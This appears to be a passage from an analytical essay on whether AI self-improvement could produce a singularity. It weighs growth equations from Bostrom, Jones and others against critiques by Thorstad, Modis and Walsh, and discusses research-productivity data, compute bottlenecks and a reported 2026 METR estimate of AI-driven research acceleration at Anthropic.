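Here *I* is the system's intelligence. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort required for each additional unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, because dividing effort by the effort needed per unit gives the number of units gained. Any forecast depends on further assumptions about how optimization power and recalcitrance change as the system improves.

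Bostrom expects optimization power to rise because the system will do a growing share of the design work itself. In his worked example, he also assumes that constant effort would double intelligence every 18 months, in line with past progress in hardware and software. An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper quotes his comment that this assumption "entails recalcitrance declining as the inverse of system power". Thorstad reports that, under Bostrom's assumptions, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

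These figures follow if human effort stays fixed while the system's own effort starts at the same level and grows in proportion to I. With I = 1 at the start, the equation becomes dI/dt = mI(1 + I), where m is (ln 2)/18 per month. The table compares this case with two others that make different assumptions about recalcitrance but keep everything else the same, including the initial growth rate.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Effort needed for each doubling | Time to thousandfold intelligence |
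|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Same as the last | 18 months |
| Stays constant | Twice the last | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | Four times the last | 2,100 years |

Falling recalcitrance here amounts to Solomonoff's assumption that every doubling takes the same work, though it sounds like a claim that research gets easier. Recalcitrance measures effort per unit of improvement, and each doubling contains more units than the last, so effort per unit must fall for the work per doubling to stay the same. If recalcitrance is constant, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and growth is very close to exponential instead of hyperbolic.

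Thorstad rejects the 18-month doubling in Bostrom's example because it treats gains in hardware as equal gains in intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a critical review of Bostrom's book, quotes his statement that the equations are "intended for illustration only". He also wrote that his assumption about recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also means that the example can't support Bostrom's view that the passage to superintelligence will very probably take years at most, and possibly only days. That view needs separate evidence that recalcitrance will be low.

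### The economics of ideas

Economists already had an equation in which research can get harder. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity.

The exponent λ describes crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work and all of them must coordinate. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1. Solomonoff argued that human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to everything the other parts know. A machine with n times the capacity would then produce much more than n times the science, which corresponds to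 a λ above 1. He offered this as an afterthought and had no data for it, but it is a reason not to assume that a limit observed in people also applies to AI.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a per-unit growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0.5, then once technology is four times as advanced, the same number of researchers achieve only half the percentage growth. If β is zero, as in Solomonoff's model and Bostrom's example, the percentage doesn't fall.

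With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Yet income per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2 percent or so a year for well over a century. Jones attributes this to exponential growth in the number of researchers. If that number grows at a rate n, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/β, where the extra researchers just make up for the extra difficulty. A report on explosive economic growth from Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, puts the probability that models of this type explain the recent exponential period at about 75 percent. On this account, steady exponential growth is not inherent to technology and would slow if the number of researchers stopped growing.

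AI could change where the researchers come from. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that the software gets out of a unit of computing power. Let C be the computing power available for AI research. If AI does all the work, research labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the equation has the form dA/dt = kA^r with

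r = 1 + λ − β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would be 1 − β. If AI does the research instead, the exponent rises by λ, because better software also provides more researchers. Open Philanthropy describes a similar loop in economic history. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could replace human labour would restore it, since higher output could pay for more of them.

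The table uses k = 0.1 per year and A = 1 at the start.

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 years | 1.0 year | 29 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.7 years | 50 years | 231 years |

Each time A doubles, the additional labour multiplies A's growth rate by 2^λ and the additional difficulty divides it by 2^β. Growth is therefore singular if λ exceeds β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if β exceeds λ. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β r. When λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 19 percent less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 33 years. If the two values are exchanged, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last.

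### What the equation changes

The per-unit growth rate is now constant only if λ and β are exactly equal. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because any difference between them, however small, eventually produces a completely different curve. The criticism that the singularity hypothesis assumes exponential growth therefore does not apply to this version.

The objection that ideas get harder to find is also insufficient, since β already represents that. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis build falling research productivity into their models, but replies that even a slow fall becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. However, the growth of the research workforce compounds too. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, ten doublings make a given percentage gain 32 times as hard to achieve but raise the effect of the additional labour 256-fold,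 so the per-unit growth rate is eight times its initial value. Thorstad's conclusion follows if β exceeds λ, which must be determined by measurement.

However, the equation holds λ and β constant while A grows by many orders of magnitude. This is a weaker assumption than a constant growth rate, but it needs a range of validity just as much. The equation also has no upper limit on A and no minimum time for designing and training the next system.

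The assumption that C is fixed also matters. If computing power instead grows at a rate g and β is larger than λ, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λg/(β − λ). For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, that is five thirds of g, so efficiency grows exponentially even though r is only 0.7. A steady exponential trend in AI software is therefore compatible with an r well below 1, as long as computing power keeps growing.

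Efficiency is the quantity that grows in this model, and Ord says the model describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. When A rises a thousandfold, the same computers do a thousand times as much research work of the same quality. Good, by contrast, was talking about machines that could design what no human could. Ord regards the model as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but notes that there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion. Additional labour alone could still have dramatic effects. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine a research community a hundred times as large, which would give the world relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, lasers and digital computers in a single year.

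Such a year is possible only if AI can do every part of the work. The step L = CA leaves out human researchers and any task that requires them. Ord notes that a more complicated model can mix human and AI labour, with the AI share rising over time. The result changes greatly if that share never reaches 100%. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which only nine tenths of the processes can be sped up, so the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. If the same were true of research, effective labour would level off at ten times its original amount, and the exponent would fall back to 1 − β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r would drop from 1.3 to 0.5.

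The remaining tenth could be something other than thinking. In defending Bostrom, MIRI describes AI scientists that think a million times faster than people and make 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. It then concedes that if a breakthrough needs a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than the speed of thought.

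## The argument that the exponential model is invalid

Bottlenecks are an objection to one part of the feedback loop. Other critics reject the growth curve as a whole, and their points fit together into one argument:

1. A quantity grows exponentially only while its per-unit growth rate stays constant.
2. Nothing in the nature of technology guarantees a constant rate.
3. A fitted curve supports a long projection only within a range of validity that someone has stated and given good reasons for. Nobody has done this for technological growth.
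4. The predicted singularity lies far beyond the data.
5. The curve therefore gives no good reason to expect a singularity.

The first premise is mathematical, and the conclusion follows if the other premises are true. But the conclusion is only about whether the exponential curve is evidence for a singularity. A singularity could still happen for other reasons.

Kurzweil states where his curve stops applying, so it is unfair to him when critics say, as they often do, that believers in the singularity never give a limit. The better complaint is that his fitted curve can't hold up to the limit he gives.

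### What would have to reproduce

Bacteria can multiply at a constant rate because each cell contains everything it needs to make another, so twice as many cells make twice as many new ones. Technology has no obvious unit that plays the cell's role, and the candidates differ a good deal.

New chips come from factories, not from other chips, and a factory's output depends on its equipment and orders. Anyone can divide a year's output by the number of chips in use and call the result a growth rate per chip, but it will change whenever buyers spend more or less. Moore's law describes improvements in chip design, not the growth of a population of chips.

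Researchers come closer to growing exponentially, since they train other researchers. If each researcher trained two successors over a career, their number would double every generation. That could continue only while researchers were a small part of the workforce, and the constant growth rate would apply to the number of researchers rather than to their discoveries.

Capital can grow at a constant rate under some conditions. A savings account earns the same percentage whether it holds a hundred dollars or a million, because even a million is tiny compared with the economy. But if an economy doubles its factories but not its workers, the new factories stand partly idle and the return on each factory falls. Machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove this obstacle. Factories run by machines could then build more factories and machines at a steady rate until energy or raw materials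 ran out. This case is the closest match to the bacteria, whose growth is also limited by resources.

The last candidate is a running copy of an AI system. Copying the software is quick, but each copy needs hardware to run on. Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $30,000 and a copy earns $15,000 a year after running costs. Two copies then pay for a third each year, so the number of copies grows by 50 percent a year. This rate stays constant while there are too few copies to affect prices. Once there are many, they compete for the same work and the same chips. If earnings per copy halve and the price of hardware doubles, growth falls to 12.5 percent a year. Research by the copies could also raise the rate by making hardware cheaper or the software more efficient. A constant rate is therefore a special case, and it describes growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in the intelligence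 of each copy.

So the second premise is right that technology isn't guaranteed to grow at a constant rate. But growth can be exponential without a reproducing unit if something else keeps the rate steady, such as a growing supply of resources. In the physical model of *Modes of Growth in Dynamic Systems* (2012), a system grows by drawing energy from a reservoir. With a fixed total supply, growth begins exponentially and then saturates. If discoveries keep enlarging the reservoir at two thirds of the system's growth rate, the system's growth rate stays constant.

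Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, makes a stronger claim about resources. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) lists him among the critics who expect machine intelligence to reach a ceiling. In a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, he argues that a computer that can design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, and that exponential growth requires "the exponential consumption of resources". This is true of bacteria but only partly of technology. Engineers put millions of times more transistors on a chip by shrinking them, without using millions of times more silicon. Shrinking has a limit too, since Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

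### Curves outside their range

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, Piet Hut (2017), an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study, compares predictions of a technological singularity to a failed model of the atom. Physicists once pictured the atom as a small solar system, but a quick calculation showed that the orbiting electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would be infinite. Hut recalls that nobody took this as a realistic prediction. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong and spent decades developing quantum theory to replace it. Hut thinks predictions of a technological singularity should be treated the same way, because an infinity shows that "new laws or regularities will set in".

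An exponential never becomes infinite, so this reasoning applies only to hyperbolic models. Hut's objection to exponentials is simpler. He argues that nobody can extend them "beyond their range of validity", and adds that even Moore's law is saturating.

Hut's two main examples also support different conclusions. The solar-system model of the atom was wrong from the start, because electrons don't spiral inwards at all. In his other example, the black hole, general relativity predicts a point of infinite density. Physicists expect a better theory to remove this infinity, but the collapse and the horizon from which nothing returns are real. An infinity in a model of AI shows that the model fails somewhere, but not whether it fails before growth starts or after most of the predicted growth has happened.

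In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls the path to the singularity a "simple-minded extrapolation." His example is brain-machine interfaces. In 2002, people could use one to send 2 bits a minute to a computer. Four years later, they could send 40 bits a minute, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

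That forecast rests on two measurements, and many curves fit any two points. An exponential through them gives almost 180,000 letters a minute in 2020, and a straight line gives about 22. Speech, at roughly 150 words a minute, is far from both. Nordmann also points out that users must concentrate intensely to send each bit, a limit the numbers leave out.

He also points out that Moore's law predicted progress well partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. This explains a steady growth rate without any reproducing unit. It also suggests a limit to the model's validity, since the trend can last only while companies find the next step possible and worth paying for. Nanotechnology and brain science had no such road map, so applying the same curve to them was unjustified.

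Nordmann's claim that technology has not accelerated at all is weaker. He compares his own life, which began in 1956, with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. The comparison depends heavily on which inventions count, and commenters on the article posted long lists of later ones. One also pointed out that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and Good's argument doesn't need it.

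### Modis's S-curves

Hut and Nordmann say that the exponential may stop. Modis, the physicist who reads Kurzweil's milestones as part of an S-curve, goes further. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he says that natural growth was never exponential and that every apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He also tries to work out how much growth is left.

When an S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent above it. Modis takes this as the point where nobody could still confuse the two, and the S-curve can then grow roughly sevenfold before reaching its ceiling. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), a shorter statement, treats 13 percent as the upper limit for the "knee", where growth begins to look explosive. In his historical examples, the knee comes at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling, so later growth never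 exceeds a factor of 14. Kurzweil places many technologies near their knee, and on this view they can't grow enough to cause a singularity.

The calculation is right, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential is at most 13 percent of the way to its ceiling, and it could be at a millionth of one percent. To rule this out, Modis assumes that a process below 10 percent of its potential can't have a serious impact on society. He supports this by comparing such a process to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat while it is small, but there is no reason the assumption should hold for computers.

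Modis expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold after 2012. Thorstad reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. At that average rate, the number would have grown 32-fold in the decade after Modis wrote, though the comparison is rough because he counted only Intel's processors. He also expected internet use in the United States to level off at 72 percent of the population, and Fisher and Severini put it at around 92 percent. But the S-curve he fitted to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988 had a ceiling of 2.3 percent of all deaths, which matched the data of the following decade.

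Fisher and Severini argue that S-curves need the same scrutiny as exponentials. A percentage of a population has a built-in maximum, but the history of technology doesn't, so fitting an S-curve to it assumes the limit that the curve is supposed to reveal. Modis's own work shows how much the choice of data matters. His curve for world population since 1900 is already flattening out, but when he uses data since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 percent.

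His best-known data are the historical milestones that Kurzweil also used. Modis collected 302 of them from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all 28 are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is then simply one divided by the gap. He fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. They forecast the following dates:

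| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis remarked that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. His list has three for that century, around 1900, 1950 and 1995, so the pattern predicted at least four events in 2025 comparable to the transistor or the internet. Far fewer occurred, so the exponential curve was wrong.

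However, this "exponential" grows by a constant factor per milestone, not per year. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, like Kurzweil's chart, and reaches infinity around 2023. The failure is therefore evidence against a hyperbolic model of cosmic history. It is only weak evidence about computing power per dollar, which kept growing exponentially over the same years.

It also doesn't confirm the S-curve, whose next milestone isn't due until 2033. If historians count the AI systems of the early 2020s as the 29th milestone, the exponential will have placed it more than a decade too early and the S-curve more than a decade too late. The S-curve also puts the peak of change in the mid-1990s, and Modis infers from the curve's symmetry that the universe will end in about 15 billion years.

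The data are too weak to support such large conclusions, and Modis openly acknowledges their weaknesses. He supplied the dates for one timeline himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's assignment for a class. In an afterthought, he suggests that there may be no acceleration at all, and that there appears to be one because people remember recent events better and consider them more important. If so, the milestones support neither curve.

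Modis also answers Kurzweil's series of S-curves by arguing that successive S-curves add up to a larger one, which levels off as well. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four such phases, and Italy built its railways in three. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that the physical limits of computation still leave room for improvement by a factor of trillions. Both men therefore expect growth to level off but disagree about how high it will go first, a question that fitting curves to the early growth won't settle.

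### Growth without an explosion

In a second post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten accepts exponential growth for the sake of argument but denies that it leads to an explosion. He points out that a savings account paying 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but nobody would call the result a "wealth explosion".

The example shows only that exponential growth can be slow. A figure in Felten's first post is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. Felten estimates that the speed and capacity of computers rose about ten-billion-fold in fifty years, yet there was no rupture in human history. Fast exponential growth in hardware is evidently not enough by itself to cause a singularity. Either the threshold is higher, or hardware is the wrong quantity to measure.

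The AI researcher Toby Walsh defines the singularity as the point where a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives six reasons to doubt that this will happen:

- Speed is not intelligence, and a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, with no reason to be the point where runaway growth begins.
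- The ability to do a task differs from the ability to get better at learning.
- Improvements may shrink from one generation to the next.
- Intelligence may have limits, as other complex phenomena do.
- Some problems grow harder faster than computers improve.

For example, if each extra item in a problem doubles the time needed to solve it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Walsh admits that this is often the worst case, and that AI systems get by with approximate methods.

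His argument about learning was strong in 2016. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but speech recognition systems hadn't improved deep learning, and people had made every advance in the algorithms. But the sceptics in the University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) agree that AI models now generate training data, tune prompts, and write and run code that improves the software around them. They object that a model never changes its own weights (the numbers it learns in training) as it runs, and that people start every such improvement. That is a fair description of current systems, but the growth rate depends on how much of the work AI does, not on who starts it.

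Walsh rejects runaway growth, but he predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years through painful work by human programmers. He therefore expects what Kendiukhov calls a weak singularity.

A more radical objection is independent of growth curves. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible, and without such AI there can be no singularity. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, engineers could build such an AI only by emulating the human brain in software. This would take a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, which they hold is impossible for a system that complex.

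Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown, at most, that current mathematical techniques are inadequate. AI also doesn't need a perfect copy of the brain, just as a self-driving car doesn't need to be perfectly safe to be safer than a human driver. This reply seems right. If Landgrebe and Smith were correct, the shape of the growth curve wouldn't matter, so their argument can't help show that the exponential model is the weak point.

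### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the critique in its most careful form. He doesn't claim that rapid growth is impossible. He argues that the hypothesis needs exponential or hyperbolic growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, and that its defenders haven't given enough evidence for this. He has five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
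- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Growth eventually meets physical limits, such as energy supply and the size of atoms.
- Intelligence appears to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The first reason, unlike the rest, sets the burden of proof. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Defenders then have to overcome that low probability, while critics only have to show that they haven't. This argument depends heavily on whether the singularity hypothesis really does start with a low probability.

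It may not be as low as Thorstad thinks. He quotes two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person, which is seven to ten doublings. His own transistor figures contain 25 doublings at a steady average rate, so growth of this length is not unusual in technology. It would be unusual in intelligence, for which nobody has a comparable record, and over the months or years that Bostrom's version allows. Thorstad's doubts are strongest on these two points.

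Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof also supports less than he sometimes suggests. Early in the paper, he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he concludes only that nobody should have substantial confidence in it, which is what his five reasons support. A badly supported hypothesis can still be true, and someone who predicts that growth will stop before AI far exceeds human intelligence also needs evidence.

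### When the ceiling matters

The best reply to the critique is that a model can be useful over a limited range, as the exponential model of bacterial growth is for the first few hours. A forecast of the singularity requires the curve to hold only until it reaches the threshold. In his response to Modis, Vinge says the critical questions are what level of computing power and software is sufficient for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it.

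Suppose that growth really follows an S-curve and starts far below the ceiling. If the threshold is a fraction p of the ceiling, the S-curve crosses it later than the matching exponential by ln(1/(1 − p))/k. Measured in doubling times, the delay is:

| Threshold as a share of the ceiling | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 doubling times |
| 50% | 1 doubling time |
| 90% | 3.3 doubling times |
| 99% | 6.6 doubling times |
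| 100% or more | never reached |

If the threshold is at half the ceiling and the doubling time is 16 months, mistaking the S-curve for an exponential makes the forecast only 16 months too early. The objection that all growth levels off is therefore weak unless the ceiling is below the threshold or just above it. Modis and Kurzweil would both need evidence about the height of the ceiling.

The threshold could also be a growth rate. In his comment on Felten's first post for Princeton CITP, Christiano asks whether growth could reach 10 or 100 percent a year before technology hits its limits. He thinks most people would count a large enough rise as a singularity, even if growth slowed afterwards.

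The first two premises do not apply to the self-improvement argument, because most versions of it do not assume a constant rate. Ord lists 17 possible laws for how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. One is exponential growth, and seven others lead to infinity in finite time. Solomonoff's and Bostrom's equations are among those seven, while the outcome of Jones's equation depends on λ and β. Chalmers is the exception. He assumes a constant percentage gain per generation, so Walsh's point about shrinking improvements applies directly to his version.

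The critique defeats the claim that a singularity must follow simply because technology has grown exponentially. It also defeats any forecast that needs the growth rate to keep rising merely because it rose in the past, such as Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 of computing will match all human brains by 2049. A more modest forecast is still defensible if its threshold is a few doublings away and there are independent reasons to expect growth to last that long. Good's argument also survives, although its modern versions still need a range of validity. Those versions depend mainly on whether research gets harder faster than AI can add to the research workforce.

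## Whether progress gets harder as technology advances

Solomonoff assumed that every doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research, while Thorstad expects each doubling to take more than the last. Economists have measured this increase for several technologies. In the best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

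### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out the method in a working paper of the same title. They divide a technology's yearly percentage growth by the number of researchers working on it, and call the result research productivity. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year and it later takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved. Much of growth theory assumes that research productivity stays constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever, and twice as many would permanently double the growth rate.

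The count of researchers across the US economy starts from investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also covers software, music, books and films. Dividing this by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college gives the number of such people the money could have hired, so a rise in wages isn't counted as a rise in research.

Research productivity fell in nearly every case they examined:

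| What research was improving | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% | 14 years |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5% | 14 years |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Individual companies, on average | about 10% | 7 years |

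The company data are lower in quality than the case studies, but they cover far more of the economy. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the companies sampled.

Chip density shows how a steady exponential can hide this decline. Density grew at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, doubling every two years. The work was getting harder, but the industry kept the rate steady by expanding its research effort by almost 7 percent a year. As a rough estimate from Jones's equation, if λ is 1, a constant workforce would have raised density about a thousandfold in 42 years instead of more than two-million-fold, and density would have been growing by only 9 percent a year by the end.

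Even if each technology gets harder to improve, new ones could sustain progress, as Kurzweil's series of S-curves assumes. Bloom and colleagues test this idea with figures for the whole economy, which include the effects of new technologies. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The 1990s were a partial exception, because growth recovered by more than research effort rose. New technologies can evidently raise research productivity for a decade, but they haven't kept it constant over the long run.

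The blog Nintil describes the finding as the same yearly progress at a rising cost and mentions a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that extends it beyond the United States.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant percentage growth as the norm. After 25 doublings, the next doubling of chip density adds more than 30 million times as much as the first did, so the need for more people is hardly surprising. This is right in absolute terms, since each researcher now adds far more density than in 1970. Bloom and colleagues concede that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. On Bostrom's measure, effort per unit of improvement, chip research has become enormously easier. But percentages matter more for the singularity hypothesis, because its forecasts depend on how long each doubling takes.

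### Why harder ideas don't rule out an explosion

The number of AI researchers might double whenever chip density doubles, whereas the number of human researchers does not. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, are among those who reply that growth can still be singular as long as AI labour multiplies faster than ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, this means λ, the benefit of extra labour, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

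The findings on research productivity allow a rough estimate of the ratio λ/β. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, that is 35 percent divided by 6.8 percent, or about 5. For the US economy, where income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year and research effort by 4.3 percent, the ratio is slightly below 0.5.

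With the ratio of 5 for chips, each doubling of density takes only about 15 percent more work than the last. In Yudkowsky's speed explosion, computing speed would then become infinite after about 4.7 years instead of four. With the ratio of 0.5 for the whole economy, each doubling takes more than four times as much work as the last, so researchers who had become twice as fast would still take longer over each doubling than the one before. The growing difficulty of chip research is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, and the economy-wide figures are much stronger evidence.

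Neither number applies directly to AI. Doubling the density of a chip does not double the research ability of a program that runs on it, and new chips need new factories. The whole economy includes farming, health care and other work that advances much more slowly than software. Estimates for AI have to come from software itself. Researchers make them in a similar way, by comparing how fast programs improved with how fast research inputs grew.

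Chan and colleagues' central value for the ratio is 1.386. Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio for programs that solve linear programming problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule that meets every order. Their more elaborate model gives a median of about 1.08, and a simpler calculation from the same history gives about 1.5. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42.

That interval is wide enough that the data don't exclude a slowdown. If β is 1, a value of 0.82 makes each doubling take 13 percent longer than the last. At 1.08, each takes 5 percent less time, and at 2.42, 63 percent less. The central estimates imply acceleration, but the choice of statistical method changes the result by about as much as the difference between 1.08 and Chan and colleagues' value. Applying a ratio measured on one kind of software to the design of large AI models is also a guess.

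### Whether copies of an AI count as researchers

These estimates also describe teams of people, whereas an explosion would depend on copies of AI systems. If a laboratory could duplicate its best engineer, each copy would have the same training, habits and blind spots, so a thousand copies might all overlook the same good idea. Disagreement between people with different backgrounds has often helped science advance, and a laboratory of copies would have much less of it. On this view, λ is lower for AI than for people.

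A laboratory that hires a thousand more engineers has to accept less and less able people, whereas the thousandth copy is as good as the original. The copies could also study different subjects and diverge over time. Both points suggest a higher λ. For a few copies, consistent quality seems to matter more than the lack of variety, because excellent engineers are known to be scarce. For a million, the lack of variety could matter more, but no human laboratory is large enough to provide a comparison.

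Critics also point out that language models often need many times more computing power for a small gain in accuracy. This matters if all copies of a model answer the same question and somebody picks the best reply. It matters less if the copies work on different problems, as members of a research department do.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

Even a perfect copy needs to test its ideas. AI researchers do this by training and running models, which takes chips as well as time. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on the chips. The dispute is about how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

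Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour.

A strong bottleneck would be worse. The table compares Greenblatt's equation with no bottleneck at all and with one in which labour and computing power are so hard to substitute that unlimited labour can only double the pace. (The formula for the last column is 2/(1/L + 1/C), where L is labour, C is computing power and both start at 1.)

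| Research labour, with computing power fixed | No bottleneck | Greenblatt's equation | Strong bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 12.6 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 2 times |

These assumptions have very different effects on the returns exponent. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 without a bottleneck. Greenblatt's equation multiplies λ by 0.55, which lowers r to 0.94, so the example that reached infinity after 33 years instead grows more slowly than an exponential. Under the strong bottleneck, r eventually drops to 0.5, as it does when AI can't do every part of the research.

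The threshold for an explosion therefore depends on how the ratio was estimated. An estimate from years in which laboratories expanded their staff and computing power together measures the effect of both, so it would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for labour alone to sustain an explosion. If the estimate already separates the two effects, the threshold remains 1.

Some substitution is plausible because researchers with more time can plan experiments more carefully, catch errors before a long training run and test ideas on small models. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought raises the possibility that much progress depends on algorithms whose advantage appears only at a larger scale. Small experiments would miss these algorithms, however much labour went into them.

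### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By 2026, AI was doing enough research inside some companies for outsiders to look for its effects directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI developer Anthropic. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

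The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment allows for a wider range, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

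The result also depends on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and only 1.4 when the data include models from other developers. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Many of the tests are also close to saturation, with few questions left for the best models to get right. This evidence makes an acceleration likely, but a doubling is only the central estimate.

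METR credits AI with perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

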